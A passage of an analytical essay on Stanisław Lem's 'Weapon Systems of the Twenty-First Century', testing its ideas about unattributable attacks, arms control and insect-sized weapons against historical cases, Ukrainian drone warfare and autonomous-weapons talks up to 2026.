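Lem borrows his formula from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which "War is peace" is a slogan of the ruling party, and says that his world reached the same condition without a totalitarian conspiracy. Orwell's rulers keep a war going to use up wealth and keep the population obedient, so a citizen who got hold of the right document could learn the truth. In "Weapon Systems" there may be no such document, because a government hit by a hurricane may know as little about its cause as the people whose houses it destroyed. The staged disasters, however, do resemble Orwell's novel, in which one character suspects that the government fires the rockets that fall on London.

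Lem argues on philosophical grounds that once natural and artificial protein are the same, nobody can distinguish a deliberate misfortune from a blameless one. That doesn't follow, because two identical things can have different histories, and those histories often leave evidence elsewhere. Arson and an electrical fault can leave the same ashes, for example, but an investigator can still find out who bought petrol the day before.

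### Eleven droughts

Suppose a country suffers eleven droughts, ten natural and one caused by its only rival, and the attack leaves no distinct trace. If the country retaliates after every drought, it is wrong ten times in eleven. A government that wants to punish only real attacks should therefore hold back, unless it values punishing a guilty rival more than ten times as much as it fears striking an innocent one. It is hard to imagine a nuclear power having that preference when its rival is also nuclear. The rival can work this out and attack without fear of retaliation.

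Retaliating blindly wouldn't deter the rival either. The first natural drought would probably start the war, so the rival would gain little by behaving well.

The example is weak because it assumes that the drought is the only evidence. The rival may have bought up grain a month earlier, or made demands that only a hungry country would accept. An agent may report an order to attack, or a laboratory may find an unfamiliar device in the soil. Before any such evidence, the odds of an attack are one to ten. A clue that is ten times as likely after an attack as after a natural drought makes the odds even, and one that is fifty times as likely raises them to five to one, a probability of 83%.

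Lem's staged disasters weaken this reply, because people can also plant clues. Suppose the clue turns up after 50% of attacks and 1% of natural droughts, which makes it fifty times as likely after an attack. If somebody who wants a war plants it after another 9% of natural droughts, it becomes only five times as likely after an attack, and the probability of an attack given the clue drops from 83% to 33%.

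Deterrence is harder when there are more suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, receives an unreliable signal about who attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who can then attack more safely. Better detection can even weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it reveals are hard to attribute.

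Disease is the part of Lem's list that investigators know best, and their record is mixed. Koch, Lopes and colleagues (2020), in *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism*, went through the usual warning signs of an attack and found exceptions to each. One sign is an outbreak that starts in several places at once. The anthrax letters of 2001 fit that pattern, but so did a natural outbreak of tularaemia, a bacterial disease, that reached several districts of Kosovo at once in 1999 and 2000, amid political tension. Laboratory manipulation leaves traces in a microbe's genome, according to *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems*, but many attackers wouldn't need to alter the microbe. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* also warns against treating genomic data alone as proof. Health agencies rarely look for an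 attacker because they assume by default that an epidemic is natural, as *Converging and emerging threats to health security* points out.

The decisive evidence has often come from people. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh sect put a common strain of *Salmonella* into restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials first blamed food handlers. The truth came out a year later, after the sect's leader publicly accused his lieutenants. From 1967 to 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes to prolong the monsoon, flying more than 2,600 flights. Nobody on the ground could have distinguished that rain from any other. Journalists used leaks to expose the operation, and the Pentagon admitted it to the Senate in 1974. Both cases suggest that unhumanization threatens attribution more than mimicry does, because a war run by machines from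 design to attack involves far fewer people who might talk.

Without a confession or a leak, a dispute can stay open. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of "biological aggression" with insects that ruin crops. The Independent reported the Cuban claim that a small plane registered to the State Department had released the insects and that they had wiped out potato fields in Matanzas province. In a letter published by The Irish Times as *US Policy On Cuba*, the US Embassy categorically denied the accusation and said that the plane had been on its way to Colombia on 21 October 1996. In August 1997 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva for three days. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that a number of them thought some matters remained unresolved. According to a news report archived by the Federation of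 American Scientists, the chairman said that both the flight and the infestation had taken place, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link. A smaller group of diplomats continued until December and also reached no definite conclusion. The two countries did not go to war over the dispute. Lem hardly considers that uncertainty, while it protects an attacker, also gives the victim a reason to wait.

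### A proof that disarmament is impossible

Lem's narrator says he has seen a mathematical proof that arms talks can't succeed. He doesn't show the "general theory of conflicts" it belongs to, but the argument is that if negotiators need longer to reach an agreement than engineers need to invent something that changes the situation, the negotiators will always sign agreements that are already out of date. Lem imagines the ancients debating a ban on Greek fire for so long that gunpowder, which came some centuries later, arrives before they finish.

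Lem could have used a better example, the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting strategic missiles. The talks began in November 1969 and led to an agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of launchers. In 1970, during the talks, the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides could keep adding them.

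But this shows only that the negotiators counted the wrong thing. A treaty can ban a purpose or an effect without specifying the model of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans a purpose. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification, as quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*. Later that year, biologists published the first experiment in splicing genes from different organisms. The convention covered the new technique without a change to its text, and it still covers techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972.

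The second treaty, on environmental modification, reads almost like a reply to Weapon Systems, though it opened for signature in 1977. States drew it up after the cloud seeding in Indochina became public. *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a fact sheet by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the treaty forbids the hostile manipulation of natural processes if the effects on another member state are widespread, long-lasting or severe. An accompanying understanding defines widespread as several hundred square kilometres and long-lasting as months or about a season. Its examples include changes in rainfall, cyclones and ocean currents. The treaty therefore makes no distinction between diverting a hurricane with aircraft, chemicals or a swarm of synsects.

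Both treaties have gaps that Lem's states could use. A titanium worm is not a biological agent, so the ban on biological weapons would not cover it. The environmental convention protects other member states, so it doesn't forbid a government from faking a catastrophe at home. Lawyers disagree about the convention's scope, and Jarose argues in *A Sleeping Giant* that it could restrict intentional environmental damage more than a narrow reading suggests. Even so, the two treaties disprove the claim that any agreement must be obsolete from the start.

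Their record on verification is much worse. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that keep the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, ran an offensive programme until the 1990s, according to *Tularemia*, a review of the disease. The convention has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange data and in 1991 set up a group of experts to study verification, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol that followed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group was still discussing compliance and verification in August 2026, with five negotiating days left of a four-year process.

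Under both treaties, a state can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. The environmental convention has seen little activity. According to the ICRC, its members last held a review conference in 1992, and when the UN asked them in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes. No state is known to have broken the convention on a large scale, but weather modification has never worked well enough to give states much reason to do so.

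Verification has succeeded where weapons were large. In 1987, four years after Lem's text, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 of them, including the American Pershing IIs from West Germany. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors could count Pershing IIs, which were about ten metres long, but they could not count weapons the size of dust. Lem doesn't make this argument against disarmament, though it follows from his own premises and is stronger than the one he makes about slow diplomats.

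He also argues that an offer to give up a weapon only convinces the opponent that a newer one is ready. A case from 1969 supports him. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme that year without waiting for a treaty, but Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet programme, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were merely hiding their work better.

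### Weapons on the Moon

At the end of the twenty-first century, the great powers reach an agreement, but Lem leaves out its terms, saying the subject belongs to the twenty-second century.

The novel *Peace on Earth* gives a probable answer. In an early chapter its hero, the astronaut Ijon Tichy, receives a book called *The Unhumanization of Weapon Systems in the Twenty-first Century* and reads a shortened version of the invented history. The author's name is Meslant, an anagram of "Stan Lem". Several figures have changed. A Second World War aircraft costs as much as twenty cars instead of thirty, and the meteorite falls seventy million years ago instead of sixty-five. Lem evidently didn't consider these numbers part of the forecast. He adds that poor countries can go on fighting with live soldiers, but only against opponents as outdated as themselves.

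The novel is the later of the two texts, although sources date it anywhere from 1984 to 1987. Author Wars' *Pokój na Ziemi*, a record of the first Polish edition, gives Lem's own date for the text as May 1984, seven months after Weapon Systems appeared in German. The novel first came out in Swedish translation in 1985, then in German in 1986. The Polish edition is dated 1987, though its publisher's note gives June 1986 as the end of printing. The English edition followed in September 1994, when Kirkus Reviews said the book extended the ideas about weapons in *One Human Minute*.

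In the novel, the powers sign a Geneva Agreement that sends all weapons to the Moon. Each state gets its own sector, where machines go on designing and testing weapons in secret, and Kirkus Reviews describes the intended result as a "self-adjusting stalemate". The agreement restricts where weapons may be and leaves open what they are, so no invention can make it obsolete. Lem had found a way round his own proof. (A real treaty stands in the way of this one, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon.)

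The Earth is at peace, but nobody knows what the machines are doing, and people begin to fear an invasion from the Moon. The Lunar Agency sends Tichy to find out. He accidentally brings back lunar dust produced by decades of fighting among the machines. The dust spreads and destroys the Earth's computers and the information stored in them, though no government ordered an attack.

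## Readers and real weapons, 1986 to 2026

The first American reviewers enjoyed Weapon Systems as satire and accepted its reasoning without question. Kirkus Reviews called it "provocative, frightening, and plausible". The New York Times critic, whose review appears on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, found it witty and "occasionally hilarious". The critic credited Lem with explaining mathematically why very complex weapons are unreliable, but missed his mistake about the million-part system. Neither reviewer compared the synsects with any weapon then in development.

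Lem (2001), in *A Challenging New World*, returned to miniature technology but mentioned neither Weapon Systems nor tiny weapons. He wrote about logic gates made of a single molecule and microscopic vehicles that might carry medicine through the bloodstream. He called detailed predictions "simply impossible", but he also predicted that computer design would rest on an entirely new molecular technology in five years or less. That had not happened by 2026, when computers still ran on silicon.

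The literary scholar Horn gives the text a closer reading in *Das Leben ein Schwarm*, a German essay from the late 2000s or later, treating it as Lem's explanation of why the swarm in *The Invincible* can defeat the dream weapons of a Cold War general. Horn also points out that swarming is one of the oldest tactics in war, used from Alexander the Great to the battles for Grozny, and that it belongs to wars between unequal opponents. The point about unequal opponents fits the novel better than "Weapon Systems", in which equally rich powers send swarms against each other.

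Zebrowski complained in 2021 that robot ethicists keep starting from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and almost never from Lem. *Moral Machines* (2009), a standard book in the field, devotes at least eighteen pages to Asimov's laws. Zebrowski quotes Weapon Systems on artificial instinct, treating the idea as a contribution to the philosophy of mind, but does not mention the synsects. Zebrowski mentions drones only in the paper's abstract, in a list of topics that philosophers of AI study.

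By June 2026 the text had a reputation as prophecy. In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted several long passages and added little except that Lem is always worth reading. The passages describe microarmies, machines that need no link to a command centre, and soldiers who have to abandon the battlefield. Cowen left out the dismissed officers, the computers that advise ministers and the disasters that might be attacks, so a reader of the post would think the text was a forecast about hardware.

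### The swarm debate without Lem

Military writers reached similar ideas by a different route. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, proposed that small, networked units should attack from many directions at once. Sean Edwards, a doctoral student of theirs, described how such units converge on a target, strike and scatter again. Lem's telotropic weapons also converge but don't scatter afterwards.

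Paul Scharre applied the idea to robots in *The Coming Swarm* (2014), a report for the Center for a New American Security. People would supervise the mission, and the machines would manoeuvre on their own. Scharre also had a better economic argument than Lem's crossing price curves. He compared what an attacker pays for many cheap machines with what a defender pays to stop them. If stopping them costs enough more than buying them, the attacker can exhaust the defender.

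The media scholar Crogan criticizes both works in *Visions of Swarming Robots*. Arquilla and Ronfeldt draw lessons from ants, bees and wolves despite warning that armies can't closely imitate animal swarms. Scharre illustrated a talk with animated maps of robots, ships and tanks, but Crogan found no villages, farmers or people travelling to a wedding on them. Scharre did warn that automated forces might start a "flash war", and wanted people to keep making the most critical decisions. Crogan asks how these supervisors could understand a crisis that moves faster than they can think. This objection is serious when two swarms fight each other, but less so when a swarm attacks a bridge, because a commander can take a day to approve the attack.

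Lem's narrator would agree with Crogan about the supervisors, and concludes that they must be removed. But Crogan never mentions Lem. Neither does Werber (2014) in *Drohnen*, although that essay examines how novels shape public ideas of drone swarms and discusses Ernst Jünger, Michael Crichton and Daniel Suarez. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, expects small weapons to challenge the "few and exquisite" systems of present armies. Lem makes the same complaint about aircraft. If these writers didn't get the idea from him, their agreement is some independent evidence for it.

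The closest recent match to a synsect appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the dangers of very fast technological progress. It estimates that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. The calculation allows each drone a box of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres but gives the volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the right figure, the ten billion drones it assumes would need 320,000 cubic metres, and its hangar holds about 260,000. One drone for each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive would just about fill the hangar, so the conclusion still holds. For microrobots in warfare, the paper cites a study by a researcher named Solem, not Lem.

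### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Small, cheap and numerous weapons arrived decades before Lem expected them, though they are far larger than insects. According to OSW, the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, drones became the Ukrainian army's main strike weapon at the front and often replaced scarce artillery shells. In early 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. A pilot flies these small aircraft into the target while watching through the drone's camera. The budget was less than $600 per drone, so one F-35A fighter costs as much as more than 130,000 of them. A senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee told The New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides.

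Hitting a target usually takes more than one drone. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. At a failure rate of 70%, each hit costs about $2,000 in drones, and a tank may take several hits. The total is still very small compared with the price of a tank.

Valerii Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, draws nearly the same conclusion as Lem. According to a commentary from a Polish research institute (IEŚ 2026), he argues that numbers and heavy weapons are losing importance to cheap drones and electronic warfare. Ferguson (2025) thinks even this understates the change, because drones threaten much more than tanks and planes. But Russia also relies on glide bombs of 250 kilograms and more, which crewed jets release from far behind the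 front. A drone carrying a kilogram or two of explosive can't knock down a large building, so states still need larger weapons for that.

### Who chooses the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report in which experts say these were probably the first deaths Russia had caused without a person controlling or approving the final attack. Operators had earlier directed the drone towards a specific location, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

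The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that this one was fully autonomous. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says that people had decided to attack gas tanks and had picked the service station, so the drone had little left to choose. He also points to older weapons that do as much, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then crashes into it.

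Sparrow is right that the choice was small, but Lem's synsects don't choose much either. A drone that recognizes a gas tank and dives at it, without identifying who is standing beside it, is much closer to Lem's hunting wasp than to a human soldier. It also shares the wasp's weakness, since an enemy who knows what it looks for can build decoys. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in the wreckage and could read its unencrypted object-recognition software.

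Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot. Radio jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, as Lem expected nuclear explosions to do. Armies have responded with software that follows a target after the pilot has marked it, and with fibre-optic cable, often more than ten kilometres long, that unrolls behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. Lem assumed that a broken link would force armies to do without the pilot, and didn't consider that they might prefer to improve the link.

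Swarms are at an even earlier stage. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) recalls that some theorists expected machines in constant contact with one another to do away with tactics based on orders from above. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a typical Ukrainian swarm consisted of three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and that the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes themselves. Such a swarm, far smaller than the ones Lem imagined, needed a crew of three for a mission that had previously taken nine people.

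Machines have gone further in the work of staff officers. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) retells an investigation by +972 Magazine of Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and produced a list of more than 37,000 names. The Israeli army approved the program two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, although a check of a random sample had found it wrong 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources. If the investigation is right, officers were like Lem's ministers, who make the decisions but get their facts from a computer.

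### How small a weapon can be

The smallest drone in wide military use is probably the Black Hornet, a Norwegian-made reconnaissance helicopter. One version weighs 33 grams and can fly for about 25 minutes, up to two kilometres from its operator. It carries cameras but no explosives.

Robots the size of real insects exist in laboratories. The bumblebee-sized flyer that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites weighs about three quarters of a gram and can hover for more than 15 minutes, but it gets its electricity through a wire. In 2019 Harvard researchers flew a wireless robot that weighed about a quarter of a gram. It ran on solar cells under lamps much brighter than sunlight and stayed in the air for less than a second.

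Power is the main obstacle. The Harvard robot used about 0.12 watts, nearly half a watt per gram. If a fifth of such a machine's weight were a good lithium battery, which stores about 900 joules per gram, the battery would run out after roughly seven minutes. At five metres a second, the robot could fly two kilometres in that time in still air, but it would make no progress against a gentle breeze of the same speed. Real locusts can cross a sea because they burn fat, which stores about forty times as much energy per gram as the battery. Lem's synsects could drift on the wind like dust, but the wind would then determine which targets they reached.

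None of this refutes Lem, who set his microarmies in the second half of the century, but the part of his forecast about artificial insects has not yet come true.

### Instinct and the large models

Lem recommended artificial instinct and mocked the AI enthusiasts who taught computers to hold "stupid conversations with not too bright people". Horn thought events had proved Lem right, since AI research was increasingly giving way to work on swarms and artificial life. Zebrowski praised the joke about conversations as late as 2021, in a paper that also listed the faults of the language model GPT-3. The joke has aged badly, because the leading AI systems are now large general models that learned mainly from human writing, and work on conversation led to systems that can also program and do mathematics.

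Lem had made a better guess in *Summa technologiae*. According to the blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, he expected machine intelligence to evolve without anyone designing it. Training a neural network, which involves adjusting billions of numbers step by step until the results improve, is closer to evolution than to copying the nerves of a wasp.

Lem's prediction that weapons would run on instinct looks more accurate inside the weapon itself. A small drone can't carry a data centre or reach one when its signal is jammed, so it needs a modest program that does one job. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had such a program, though this kind of object recognition is usually learned from examples, whereas Lem's engineers build the behaviour in. Even a program like this needs too much power for a synsect. The least power-hungry computers in the Jetson Orin series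 use about seven watts, around sixty times what the Harvard robot needed to fly.

### Soldiers, cables and outages

Human armies haven't disappeared. President Putin said in September 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian soldiers were at the front. Drones have made it very dangerous for them to move in the open, so they hide, spread out and advance in groups of two or three. Soldiers are still needed to occupy the ground, though this may change. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured a position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Ukraine's shortage of infantry gives it a strong reason to try this again, which supports Lem's view that governments replace soldiers when they run out of willing ones.

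The other half of Lem's forecast, war that looks like accident, is harder to check because a successful attack would leave no evidence. The known cases differ from his. On Christmas Day 2024 a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and Finnish police boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil. Investigators found a drag mark almost 90 kilometres long on the seabed and recovered the anchor. The ship's officers denied intent and blamed a technical fault. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the charges because Finland had no jurisdiction. The police had identified the ship and the anchor and could question the crew, but they couldn't establish whether it was sabotage. An attacker who can blame a badly maintained anchor doesn't need synsects to hide sabotage.

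Several outages in one week of November 2026 looked more like Lem's story. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

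That finding is stronger evidence than it would be after one of Lem's droughts, because computer networks keep records that their owners can search. It isn't proof, since a skilled intruder may delete the records. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on hurried repairs to security flaws, many of which AI had found. The outage fits neither of Lem's two categories, attacks and accidents, because the defender damaged itself while preparing for an attack.

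### Thirteen years in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and the governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that act without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer.

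The talks had been going on for about nine years when Nvidia released the type of computer that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia. A rule requiring human control would still apply to newer computers, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft with different software. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the software on the computer they found only because nobody had encrypted it.
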